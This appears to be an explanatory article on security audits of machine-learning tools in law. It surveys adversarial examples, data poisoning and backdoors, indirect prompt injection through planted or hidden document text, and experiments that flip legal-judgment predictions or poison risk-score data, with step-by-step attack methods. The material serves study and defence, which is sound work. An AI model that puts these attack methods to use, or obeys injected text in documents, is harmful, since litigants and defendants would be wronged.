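# Security audits of machine-learning systems used in law: cyberattacks and corrupted data

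## Predictive legal tools, the ways they can be attacked, and what a security audit is

A predictive legal tool is software that learns from past legal data and produces a score, prediction, ranking, summary or draft for use in legal work. Probation officers use such tools to estimate whether someone will reoffend, litigators use them to find the relevant emails among millions, and judges use them to condense long filings. A security audit is a documented examination of how well a system withstands attacks and corrupted data, judged against stated criteria. Audits of legal tools draw on ordinary computer security and on adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks that exploit the way a program learns from data.

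### Four kinds of tool

A risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. The Dutch probation service has used one, OxRec, since 2018, according to *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (van Bruggen, 2026), a set of answers from the state secretary for justice to parliament. Researchers at Oxford built the original formula from the records of released Swedish prisoners. It uses facts such as age, earlier violent offences, work and drug use to estimate the probability of reoffending within a fixed period.

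OxRec is simple enough that lawyers disagree about whether to call it artificial intelligence. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use it in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to examine where classical statistics stops and artificial intelligence starts, because the answer affects whether the EU's AI Act applies. The label matters much less for security, because the old records used to fit the formula and the new ones typed into it can be wrong in either case.

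A case-outcome model predicts a court's decision from a written account of the facts, a task called legal judgment prediction. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained one on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and it correctly identified whether the court had found a violation about 79% of the time. The judges had written those texts after deciding the cases, so the figure is a better measure of how well the model classifies finished judgments than of how well it forecasts new ones.

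Technology-assisted review uses machine learning to sort documents by whether a party must hand them over in litigation. Lawyers label a sample as relevant or not, and the software ranks the rest. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a magistrate judge in New York approved the method for a collection of about three million emails. Lawyers generally consider this the first American ruling to approve it.

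Language-model assistants summarise or draft documents. CoCounsel, which Casetext launched in 2023 and Thomson Reuters now sells, reviews documents and writes memos for lawyers. Judges in England and Wales have Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official accounts.

### One case, from records to decision

In this hypothetical case, a man awaits sentencing for assault, and a probation officer will use a risk score in advising the court. The case is made up, but two of the errors in it really happened.

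The route begins years earlier, in police, court and prison records, which can be wrong from the start. Some Dutch judgments carry the wrong person's name. NPO Radio 1's *Ergernis binnen ministerie van Justitie over rol OM en Rechtspraak bij naamfouten* describes documents showing that justice ministry officials grew frustrated because prosecutors and courts would not support a solution. If the man's name is on someone else's judgment, any tool that counts earlier convictions may count that one against him.

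Developers then train the tool on the files of thousands of other people. They note whether each person reoffended and fit a formula that links the facts in the files to that outcome. Anyone who can add, change or relabel files at this stage can shift the formula for everyone it later scores, including people whose own files are accurate.

Programmers next turn the formula into working software, and the Dutch tool went wrong at this step without being attacked. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), a release from the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), one algorithm contained swapped formulas and so never predicted reoffending accurately. The inspectors calculated that about a quarter of recommendations had misjudged the risk.

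The man himself has some influence at the input stage. The officer copies part of the form from official records and fills in the rest from an interview about work, drinking or housing. The man knows roughly which answers help. If the "high" band starts at 40% and truthful answers would give him a score of 41%, a single false answer may move him down a band. An officer who dislikes him could raise his score just as easily.

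The output is a number or a band, and it passes through a screen, a report and perhaps a case-management system before a judge sees it. Someone with access to any of these could change it without touching the model. A human makes the final decision, and the officer who writes the advice and the prosecutor and judge who weigh it could each in principle notice a problem. In practice, a judge who reads "high risk" has little to compare it with. OxRec was paused after the inspection, in coordination with the prosecution service, the courts and the prison service, which commission the probation service's work. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice ministry, says the plan is to bring the tool back once all the improvements are in place, because responsible use of it makes the advice more efficient and consistent. But when the tool is wrong, it repeats the same mistake in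 file after file, whereas the mistakes of individual officers would at least vary.

The other tools work in much the same way, but their weak points are in different places. A case-outcome model reads text that a party's lawyer may have written. In technology-assisted review, the model is trained during the lawsuit on labels supplied by one side's lawyers. A language-model assistant depends almost entirely on the document someone gives it.

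### Five ways for a tool to fail

The most widely used vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current final edition of a taxonomy known as AI 100-2, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The three main goals are to stop people from getting timely output (an availability attack), to make the system produce what the attacker wants (an integrity attack), and to extract restricted information, such as sealed records used in training (a privacy attack). Most of the worry about legal tools concerns integrity attacks.

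An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model errs, although its meaning for a human reader is unchanged. The NIST glossary has a looser definition, which requires only that the altered input cause an error once the model is in use. The condition about meaning is worth keeping in law, because changing the meaning of a text is part of an advocate's ordinary work. Koneracká (2025), in *Rizikovosť modelov strojového učenia v rozhodovacej činnosti súdov*, an article on machine learning in court decisions, gives illustrations based on a Slovak sentence stating that a complainant's fundamental right was violated. In one version she replaces two letters of the word *bolo* ("was") with zeros. A clerk would see a typing error, while a model might reverse its prediction. In another version she inserts the word for "probably". This example is less convincing, because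 a right that was probably violated is legally different from a right that was violated. Koneracká did not run a model on these illustrations.

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the resulting model errs. The attacker may want to degrade the model in general or to change its output on a few chosen cases. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned records contain a pattern, such as a phrase, and the model later errs whenever that pattern appears in a new input. A backdoor attacker therefore usually needs some control over both the training data and the later inputs. An insurer or a large law firm that litigates every week has limited control over both, because developers train on public records that include its old filings, and it files new ones all the time. It does not control the labels, because the court decides who won. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning under that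 restriction *clean-label* poisoning. In document review the restriction disappears, because the lawyers who know the client's interest also do the labelling.

Prompt injection is text in a document that a language model treats as an instruction instead of as material to read. It works because these models take in instructions and data through the same channel. A user can inject a prompt directly, but the indirect form matters more in law. In that form, a third party plants the text in something the model will later process, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues list demonstrations in which injected text made a system produce false summaries or suppress certain sources. They also describe work in which planting a single document in the collection an assistant searches before answering was enough to steer its answers. Law firms are exposed to this kind of attack because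 their collections routinely contain documents from the other side.

Planted text does not have to be visible. A PDF stores machine-readable characters in a text layer, which may differ from what the page shows. Filings with hidden text have already led to court cases.

Ordinary break-ins require no knowledge of machine learning. Hackers got into the Dutch prosecution service in the summer of 2025, and Mr. Online's *Rapport* (2026) reports that investigators found that security had been inadequate for years, that nobody had acted on warnings, and that outdated systems were still in use. The disruption spread through the whole criminal justice chain. Hacking a prosecution service is different from hacking a model, but an intruder who can write to case files can alter the records a score depends on, making the score wrong even though the model works as its developers intended.

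The remaining failure is data corrupted without an attacker, such as wrong names, outdated addresses, convictions that an appeal court has since quashed, and formulas in the wrong place. A false conviction in the file of a defendant awaiting sentence affects him in the same way whether someone entered it maliciously or carelessly.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out the last two failures. They assign attacks on the surrounding computers to traditional cybersecurity, and they exclude design and implementation flaws that cause errors without an adversary. Those exclusions are reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but if an auditor used it as a complete checklist, it would not cover the swapped formulas or the break-in at the prosecution service. In *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity*, Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022) take a broader view, placing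 the weaknesses of automated legal systems at five levels: logic or design, software, hardware, system or network, and physical. They argue that a design that ignores common threats adds weakness at every level.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy and invited comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, is still the final one. Auditors who cite its attack identifiers should check them first, because an error on a page of the attack index is listed in its catalogue entry.

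### What is peculiar to law

A spam filter also faces hostile input, but its owner can discard anything suspicious, whereas a court generally has to accept what the parties file. Because litigants have a right to be heard, they already have a way to submit input, which attackers in many other fields have to find. Litigation also gives each side a reason to want errors in its own favor. A defendant benefits from a score that is too low. A company that must disclose its emails benefits if the damaging ones are ranked as irrelevant, and its opponent has trouble proving that anything is missing because it never sees the emails that were left out.

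The stakes also differ, because failure here can mean injustice on top of financial or physical damage, as Ludvigsen and colleagues point out. A wrong score may keep someone in prison, and a missed document may lose a valid claim. They also write that an adversary can halt or hijack a court system that relies mostly on automation, while one that does not rely on it is safe from this. The claim about safety seems too strong. *Justice Under Siege* (Matić Bošković and Kostić, 2026) recounts how ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, has halted the work of courts that did little more than keep their records on computers. Automation adds a risk that is harder to notice, which is that the court keeps working but gets the answer wrong.

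Anti-hacking law fits this situation awkwardly. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute, which covers unauthorised access and damage, to a series of attacks. They thought that replacing a model while someone downloads it was a straightforward violation, and that poisoning and altered inputs were arguable violations if a prosecutor could describe the altered data as code that damages a computer. They also thought that terms of service might fill some of the gaps, because some courts had treated a breach of terms as exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). None of their scenarios involves a litigant who uploads a doctored document through the court's filing portal and who plainly has permission to file. Procedural sanctions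 and professional discipline seem more natural remedies in that case.

The table sets out who might attack and what each could reach.

| Attacker | Motive | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Litigant or defendant | A lower score, a favourable prediction, less disclosure | Own answers, documents and filings |
| Lawyer | The client's success, fees, reputation | Wording of filings; labels in document review; often a subscription to the same tool |
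| Vendor | Sales, concealment of flaws | Model, code, training data and updates |
| Insider (clerk, probation officer, data labeller) | Bribe, grudge, favour, a preferred outcome | Records, labels, sometimes knowledge of the model's weak spots |
| Outside intruder | Ransom, espionage, disruption | Nothing at first, then whatever the break-in opens |

Lawyers deserve more suspicion than they usually get in the literature on court security, because they write inputs, may label training data, and can often buy the product and practise attacks on it. The vendor row covers both dishonest suppliers and those that someone else has compromised. Matić Bošković and Kostić describe courts that have come to depend on outside platforms for case files and archives, sometimes with poor vetting and weak contracts. Koneracká argues that the people who train a court's model learn its weaknesses and could exploit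 them, and that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the finished system but does not adequately address the people who trained it. Outside intruders range from criminals to states and political hackers, and many will have no interest in any particular case.

### What a security audit examines

An audit starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Auditors can draw on the rows of the table to write one. They can test whether a defendant who controls four answers on the form can move from the high band to the low one, whereas the question of whether anyone can manipulate the tool is too vague to test.

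A security audit tests what happens when someone is trying to make the tool fail, which other kinds of evaluation leave open. An accuracy study compares predictions with what later happened, on cases that nobody has tampered with. A bias audit compares errors between groups of people. In a conventional penetration test, specialists try to break into the servers, accounts and network around the tool, but a system can pass even if any litigant can mislead it with an ordinary upload. These evaluations can still find some security problems. Checking OxRec's scores against actual reoffending would have had a good chance of exposing the swapped formulas, and poisoned records about one neighbourhood might first show up in a bias audit.

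Let f be the model, x the input in a case, y the right answer, and A(x) the set of all versions of x that an attacker could produce under the threat model, including x itself. Ordinary accuracy is the share of cases in which f(x) = y. Worst-case accuracy is the share in which f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x). With long texts, A(x) is far too large to search in full, so testers try the alterations they can find and report accuracy under attack, the share of cases the model still gets right under those alterations. This figure is at least as high as worst-case accuracy, and it may be higher because a cleverer attacker may find an alteration that the testers missed.

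Robustness certificates give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Each certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a given prediction, meaning f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x). Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, the testers' attack reduces this to 50, and certificates cover 20 of the correct predictions. The worst-case accuracy is then between 20% and 50%. Both bounds depend on A(x). If the threat model allows only spelling changes and the real attacker rewrites whole paragraphs, neither bound applies.

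Security audits also go out of date. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations of generative systems measure weakness at one moment, and may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI security. The proof extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Laws and court programmes that call for security testing therefore need to specify how often to repeat it as well as what to test.

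How much an audit can find depends heavily on the auditor's access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access also includes the model, the code and the data. Vassilev and colleagues use the same terms for what an attacker knows, and add *gray-box* for everything in between, such as an attacker who lacks the model but has data of the kind used to train it. Legal tools are open to gray-box attacks, and a vendor's secrecy gives them rather little protection. Many courts publish their judgments, so an opponent can train a substitute model on roughly the same material and practise attacks on it in private. Someone with a subscription can also send the real tool enough queries to build an approximate copy. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought US copyright law would probably not prevent this, since the copy need not share any of the original's code.

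The auditor's access to a system may differ from the attacker's knowledge of it. A successful black-box attack is strong evidence of a practical problem, because an ordinary user could have done the same, but a black-box test that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which words or answers change the output most, trace odd training records to their source, and read the formulas, which is how one would expect to catch a swap. The difference between the two kinds of access is clearest with backdoors, because a good trigger phrase is rare in normal use and an auditor who can only send inputs and watch outputs would have to find it by luck.

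## Experiments that alter the text given to case-outcome models

The text given to a case-outcome model often comes from someone who wants a particular prediction. Researchers test how much wording affects predictions by altering the text of real cases and counting how many predictions change. The results vary widely. In one experiment a model lost two-thirds of its correct predictions, while in another a closely related model changed about one prediction in 300. Much of the difference probably comes from how the experimenters chose the words to alter.

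### A search for damaging words

Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, attacked models trained on three collections of judgments. The European collection has about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model predicts whether the court found any violation. The Indian collection has Supreme Court cases from 1947 to 2020, and the model predicts whether the court accepted at least one petition. The American collection has US Supreme Court cases labeled with 14 subject areas, such as civil rights and criminal procedure, so a successful attack there changes the predicted subject of a case rather than its predicted outcome.

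The models predate today's chatbots. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reads at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. Its variants Legal-BERT, trained on legal texts, and RoBERTa, trained on a larger general collection, have the same limit. The average European case runs to 1,619 words and the average American one to 5,853, so Raj and Devi gave these models only the last 512 tokens of each case. They also built H-BERT, which splits the whole text into overlapping chunks and combines the results. The 512-token cut-off is itself a weakness, though they did not test it. A litigant could keep BERT from reading the facts by adding a page or so of boilerplate at the end.

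Their attack needs the model's scores but not its code. A program deletes one word at a time and records how far the score for the original prediction falls. If M_y(X) is the score that the model gives to label y for text X, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = M_y(X) − M_y(X without w).

If the score for "violation" falls from 0.90 to 0.70 when the program deletes "handcuffed", the importance of "handcuffed" is 0.20. If a deletion changes the prediction to another label, the program also adds the rise in that label's score to the word's importance, which moves the word up the ranking.

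The program then works down the ranking and replaces words with synonyms, which it finds using word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. It keeps a replacement if the prediction is now wrong and a separate model scores the new text's similarity to the original at 0.5 or higher. Read literally, the printed procedure keeps a replacement only if it flips the prediction, so it would miss attacks that combine several replacements that each shift the prediction slightly.

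Raj and Devi fed 1,000 altered cases to the models. They then tried adversarial training: they generated altered cases, gave them the labels of the originals and added them to the training data. Each model trained on the ordinary cases three times and on the mixture seven times. Training minimised the error on ordinary cases plus the error on altered cases multiplied by a weight, γ. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models.

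| Model and cases | Before attack | Under attack | Retrained, unaltered cases | Retrained, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-BERT, European | 81.03% | 39.18% | 83.67% | 69.32% |
| BERT, European | 81.21% | 33.12% | 79.23% | 58.96% |
| H-BERT, American | 78.02% | 43.19% | 78.09% | 61.53% |
| H-BERT, Indian | 74.89% | 37.21% | 71.53% | 58.29% |
| BERT, Indian | 67.24% | 22.59% | 65.56% | 54.46% |

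BERT's 22.59% on the Indian cases is far worse than random guessing, which would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. The score can fall that low because the attack program targets only the cases that the model had answered correctly. Retraining recovered much of the loss. It lowered scores on unaltered cases in the table by up to about three points, although H-BERT improved on the unaltered European cases. Adding variety to the training data with paraphrases, made by translating cases into French and back, helped much less, and H-BERT reached only 46.10% under attack on the European cases.

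### Whether the altered cases mean the same

These figures represent errors only if the altered cases still deserve their original labels. In one Indian judgment, the program changed "failed to tell" to "faulted to tell". The phrase is ungrammatical, and a clerk would probably read it as a slip and understand the original meaning. But "faulted" suggests blame, which "failed" leaves open, and a dispute about disclosure may depend entirely on whether someone failed to tell. In another excerpt, the program changed the appellant's "statement" to "statements", which could matter to a court deciding whether his account was consistent.

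The original sentence was more garbled than the altered one. It begins "He companyld number possibly have failed to tell Gaud", and presumably once read "could not possibly have failed". No attacker caused this error, which seems to come from automatic clean-up, but losing the "not" changes the legal meaning more than anything the attack did.

The similarity check offers little protection here, because swapping one word in a text of 1,619 words hardly changes a measure of overall similarity, even if the word is "not". Raj and Devi write that an average reader should be unable to tell an altered text from a natural one, but they report no test with readers and no review by lawyers. Some of the model's apparent errors may be reasonable predictions for a case that really had changed.

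The recovery after retraining is harder to interpret. The researchers say they fed the retrained models 1,000 adversarial examples "as earlier", which could mean either new attacks built against the retrained models or the same altered cases as before. The difference is large in practice, because the old edits exploit the earlier model's weaknesses, while a real attacker would run the search again on the new model. If the researchers reused the old cases, 69.32% probably overstates how well H-BERT would do against a new attack.

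A second version of the paper, *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement System*, which the same two researchers presented at a workshop in February 2023, describes the experiments differently. It gives the minimum similarity as 0.7, limits the changes to under 20% of the text (which would still allow more than 300 changed words in an average European case), and keeps only four of the 14 American subject areas. Yet every accuracy figure is the same to two decimal places. Sorting cases into four groups is easier than sorting them into 14, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but it is still believable that models of this kind break under a targeted search, since the drops are so large and appear for every model on every collection.

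### Punctuation, function words and the law

The workshop version skips stop-words (very common words such as "the" and "of") when it ranks words for attack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) worried about these words in *Knowledge is Power*. In one European case, Legal-BERT's prediction changed from no violation to violations of five articles of the European Convention on Human Rights because a "[" was missing. In another, a missing "the" added a predicted violation of Article 5, on liberty, to one of Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment.

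Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain such errors with a causal diagram that has four parts: the legally relevant facts (C); everything else that shapes the writing, such as grammar and personal habits (N); the written description of the case (T); and the judgment (Y). C and N both affect T. C also affects Y, because the law ties the judgment to the facts, but N does not. However, a model is given only T, and learns whatever in T happens to predict Y. If a clerk who likes square brackets handles many detention cases, brackets will predict violations of the right to liberty.

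The team lists 25 sets of connections that a model might learn, 11 of which can fit the training data perfectly. Only one follows the law. An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish them, because the test and training cases come from the same court and are written in the same way.

To find out which words Legal-BERT relied on, the researchers masked words one at a time and measured the change in score, much as the attack on H-BERT did with deletions. Punctuation marks and function words dominated the most important 5%, but they also make up a large part of any English text, and the researchers' chart shows that a word's frequency among the important words follows its frequency in the training set. A random 5% of the words would therefore look much the same. Still, the chart suggests that Legal-BERT gave no special weight to words such as "detention", which is a problem in a model meant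 to predict judgments.

The team then asked legal experts which edits should leave a judgment unchanged, and tested eight kinds. Each edit either masked a function word, any single word, a punctuation mark, an auxiliary verb, an article or a preposition, or removed a paragraph number or the dot after it. The experts were cautious, so the preposition test leaves out "of", which may indicate ownership, "for", which may indicate purpose, and any preposition between numbers. For some edits, the experts said only that the judgment should stay the same in most circumstances. Masking any single word is the most doubtful edit, since the word could be "not".

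The "certified ratio" in the robustness table is the share of predictions that stayed the same after the edit, including wrong predictions, so a model that always predicted "no violation" would score 100%. Despite its name, the ratio is not a robustness certificate, because it guarantees nothing about edits that nobody tried. The "success rate" of an attack is 100% minus this ratio. Accuracy under attack, which the Indian researchers used, counts only predictions that are correct after the edit.

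On the main European task, masking a single word changed 0.34% of Legal-BERT's predictions. According to the accompanying text, irrelevant edits changed at least 14.40% of them, but that figure appears nowhere in Legal-BERT's rows for that task. Masking a single word affected two models designed for long documents far more, changing 18.11% of Longformer's predictions and 16.65% of BigBird's.

Even 0.34% may be less reassuring than it looks, because the definition leaves unclear whether the ratio counts cases or individual edits. If it is an average over every word that could be masked, a text of 1,000 words would contain, on average, three or four whose loss changes the prediction. Someone masking words at random would rarely hit one of them, but a program that tried every word would find them all. That would partly explain why the numbers here are so small when BERT's performance collapsed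 under a targeted search.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which start with a tool that extracts who did what to whom from the text. CIESAM merges the extracted statements, turns them into a shorter text and gives the model this text along with the original. CASAM changes the model's attention scores, which determine how strongly each word affects the reading of every other word. With S for the original scores and A for a grid that has 1 for pairs of words that the tool linked and 0 for the rest, the new scores are

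S′ = αS + (1 − α)(S ⊙ A),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Linked pairs keep their full score, and the scores of all other pairs shrink to a fraction α. The researchers advise a higher α when the extraction tool is more accurate. This looks backwards, because a higher α makes less use of the tool.

On unaltered text, CASAM raised Legal-BERT's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added violations, from 72.3 to 73.8 on the main European task. Its effect on robustness was tiny. Masking a word changed 0.25% of its predictions, compared with 0.34% of Legal-BERT's. On the same task, each of the eight edits changed slightly more predictions for CIESAM than for the unmodified Legal-BERT, although the paper presents CIESAM as a gain in robustness. An attacker might also be able to mislead the extraction tool by writing sentences that it parses badly.

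### Large language models given altered law

Large language models learn from far more text than BERT did, which might make them less sensitive to a stray word. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, tested this on Chinese criminal cases. Each question gave the facts of a case and four charges, one correct and three that lawyers easily confuse with it. Ten law graduate students helped to identify the confusable charges, and legal experts annotated the synonyms, a check missing from the earlier synonym attack. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, three smaller general models and Farui, a Chinese legal model. The table shows the share of correct answers the models lost on 3,323 cases.

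| Change to the case | Correct answers lost, lowest to highest across five models |
|---|---|
| A random word replaced with an ordinary synonym | None to 0.2% |
| A legally important term replaced with a legal synonym | 5% to 10% |
| "It was a fine day." added | None to 0.5% |
| Statute for a similar but wrong crime added as a reference | 3% to 31% |
| Legal elements of a similar crime added | 11% to 37% |
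| A schoolchild's opinion that the crime was a different one added | 8% to 38% |
| The same opinion from a lawyer or judge added | 19% to 44% |

Terms with legal content affected the models' predictions, but ordinary synonyms and details about the weather had little effect. Farui, the most accurate model before any attack, fell from 84.9% to 55.5% accuracy when the text included a judge's mistaken opinion. Its legal training made it more robust to many of the edits, but its predictions still depended on more than the facts of the case.

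Some rows show clearer mistakes than others. If the elements of arson appear at the end of the facts of a negligence case, a careful judge might take them as further facts. An appeal court can legitimately consider a judge's view of the case, though that view should not decide the appeal. The schoolchild's opinion is the clearest test because no lawyer would give it any weight, yet adding it reduced one model's correct answers by more than a third.

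Hu and colleagues also tried three remedies: supplying the relevant statute, asking the model to reason step by step, and showing it worked examples. None worked reliably. Worked examples nearly eliminated one small model's weakness to added legal elements, but raised Farui's losses from 12% to 27%.

Spelling mistakes remain a problem for cheaper models. Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, altered characters and words in legal tasks given to versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, and found the models vulnerable to these changes across languages. Answers tended to be more consistent in languages whose sentence structure resembles English. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, added typing errors to 100 law-exam questions, at rates from one every four words to one every two,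 and also tried surrounding the questions with descriptions of beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell for the three small OpenAI models they tested, and the models' ranking changed, though with one run on 100 questions the ranking changes could easily be chance.

Falsified legal sources do much more damage. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, used a language model to help write 1,127 multiple-choice questions on how EU laws repeal, correct or extend one another. Seven models answered 44% to 71% correctly from memory, and 68% to 98% when given the genuine documents. When the team subtly altered dates, exceptions and the relations between provisions in those documents, accuracy fell to between 13% and 32%, even though the instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

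Larger models did not do better. The largest open model in the test, with 120 billion parameters, scored 13.4%, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, had the highest score at 31.8%. The trend is not perfectly regular, but it fits the researchers' explanation that models better at using documents are also more easily misled by false ones. A lawyer working from a forged statute book would also get many of these questions wrong, but could look up the official text. The experiment therefore mostly tests how a system behaves when nobody has checked where its documents came from.

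Language models did much better in other experiments. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The files varied in whether the precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed remorseful or contemptuous. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character, which had swayed the judges. In the follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, compared with 52% for judges, and did not favour the more sympathetic party.

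These findings are compatible with the failures above. Legal education warns against being swayed by a sympathetic defendant, and the precedents in the war-crimes file were real. Nobody had searched for wording that would change the model's decision.

A model should also change its answer when the facts change in a way that matters. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their answers when they should and keep them when they should not. One type of edit added to a Chinese criminal case that the suspect had surrendered, which makes another article of the criminal code applicable. After edits that should change the result, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right set of articles about 69% of the time. The team's own system, LexGuard, reached 77% by translating statutes into logical conditions and using a solver to check them against the facts. The edits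 that should not change the result were inserted instructions, a form of prompt injection.

In experiments on models newer than BERT, random ordinary synonyms did little harm, while legal terms, quoted opinions and false authorities did a lot. But none of these experiments repeated the word-by-word search that defeated BERT, so a persistent attacker might still find an innocent-looking synonym that works. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2.

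### From public judgments to a tool in use

Most of these experiments use exam questions or published judgments, written by people who already knew the result. A deployed tool would be given different text. Posner and Saran note that most cases settle or end without a published opinion, and that published opinions lack the factual record and usually some of the briefs. A language model may also have seen the case and its outcome during training. This could make it look more robust than it is, because a model that has memorized the outcome of a famous case can give the right answer even after heavy changes to the facts.

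Lou and Shin point out that legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already tidied, with the irrelevant details removed. Real input is messier. In the US federal courts, 27% of civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one party without a lawyer. If such a person types a long, misspelled story into a tool, the tool may lose accuracy without any attacker, just as models do when researchers alter their input on purpose.

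In other respects, attacks are easier in the laboratory than they would be in practice. The program needs about 1,600 queries to rank every word of an average European case before it tries any synonyms, and each query must return a numerical score. A product that shows only "likely to win" and limits its users to 50 queries a day would slow the attack considerably, unless the attacker practised on a substitute model first. The experimental attacker also controls the whole text, while a litigant writes only one side's documents and has an opponent who may notice odd wording.

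However, a litigant has far more freedom within those documents. A lawyer can reorder events, leave out a bad fact or describe a shove as a push, and a synonym program would make none of these changes. A tool that still works after the program's edits may therefore fail when a lawyer presents the facts in the ordinary way.

A laboratory test is much better at proving that a weakness exists than at measuring how often it will cause harm. If lawyers agree that an altered judgment has the same legal meaning as the original, but the deployed model's prediction flips, the tool has that weakness, whatever the source of the text. Testing the same edits before and after an update can also show whether the update made the tool more vulnerable to them. But H-BERT's 39.18% came from a program that attacked every case it was given. The error rate in a working court would depend on how many litigants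 tried such attacks, which nobody has measured.

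## Experiments and proofs on corrupted training data for risk scores

The attacks on case-outcome models changed one text at a time, after training. Data poisoning happens earlier and can change many people's scores at once. Researchers who study it in risk scores mostly use the same few thousand records from Broward County, Florida, so faults in those records affect much of the findings.

### The Broward County records

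COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk score that several US states have used, including Florida, New York, Wisconsin and California. According to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), scores of 1 to 4 mean a low risk of reoffending within two years, 5 to 7 a medium risk, and 8 to 10 a high risk.

In 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, compiled data on people arrested in Broward County in 2013 or 2014 and assessed with COMPAS. It found that the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica put the data online, and a long argument about fairness followed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calls the data perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers still use them. *Partial Identification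 Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), for example, uses them to test a new way to measure fairness.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that ProPublica's journalists had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their COMPAS data, so a model trained on the affected files overestimates how common reoffending was. Other researchers had apparently used the files for three years without looking closely for such errors. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the data do not clearly show who was in jail before trial. It also cites advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, because results without context could distort the debate about criminal justice.

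The experiments below attack models that researchers trained themselves on the public records, not COMPAS itself. These models usually predict a new arrest within two years from facts such as age, earlier offences and the current charge. The results provide evidence about models of this kind, but little evidence about how well the commercial product would withstand an attack.

### How a few records move the boundary

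A model's decision boundary separates the cases it rates as high risk from those it rates as low risk. Suppose a simple model uses only the number of earlier arrests. Its developers calculate the average number of earlier arrests for people who had a new arrest and for people who did not, and put the boundary halfway between the two averages.

Five people without a new arrest had 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 earlier arrests, an average of 1. Five people with a new arrest had 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, an average of 5. The boundary is the midpoint, 3, so the model rates a man with four earlier arrests as high risk.

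An attacker now adds a false record of a person with 19 earlier arrests and no new one. The first average rises from 1 to 4, the boundary moves to 4.5, and the man becomes low risk although nothing in his own file has changed. If the attacker instead relabels a real record, changing the outcome of the person with six earlier arrests, the averages become about 1.8 and 4.75. The boundary then moves only to about 3.3, and the man stays high risk.

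Models used in practice consider several facts at once and usually react less to a single extreme record. A filter for unusual data might also catch a record of someone who had 19 arrests and then no more. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) describes a less conspicuous method called anchoring. The attacker picks a real person and plants records with the same or nearly the same facts, from the same demographic group, but with the opposite outcome. If two of five people with a certain profile had a new arrest, a model will probably rate that profile as low risk. Two planted records with new arrests make it four of seven, or 57%, and the rating may change to high risk. Each planted record looks ordinary because people with similar histories often have different outcomes.

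### Poisoning experiments

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to make a model treat one group worse without making it much less accurate overall. Their program starts with a real record and flips its outcome. It calculates which small changes to the record's facts would do the most damage, makes them, and repeats until further changes gain almost nothing. It keeps the values within the range found in the real data.

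They tested this on the records of 6,167 people. As the number of poisoned records grew, the model more often rated people in the disadvantaged group as likely to reoffend when they had not. It also more often rated people in the advantaged group as unlikely to reoffend when they had. Overall accuracy fell only modestly. An attacker who had to develop the attack on a substitute model did less well, and once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, the results became erratic and accuracy dropped enough to reveal the attack.

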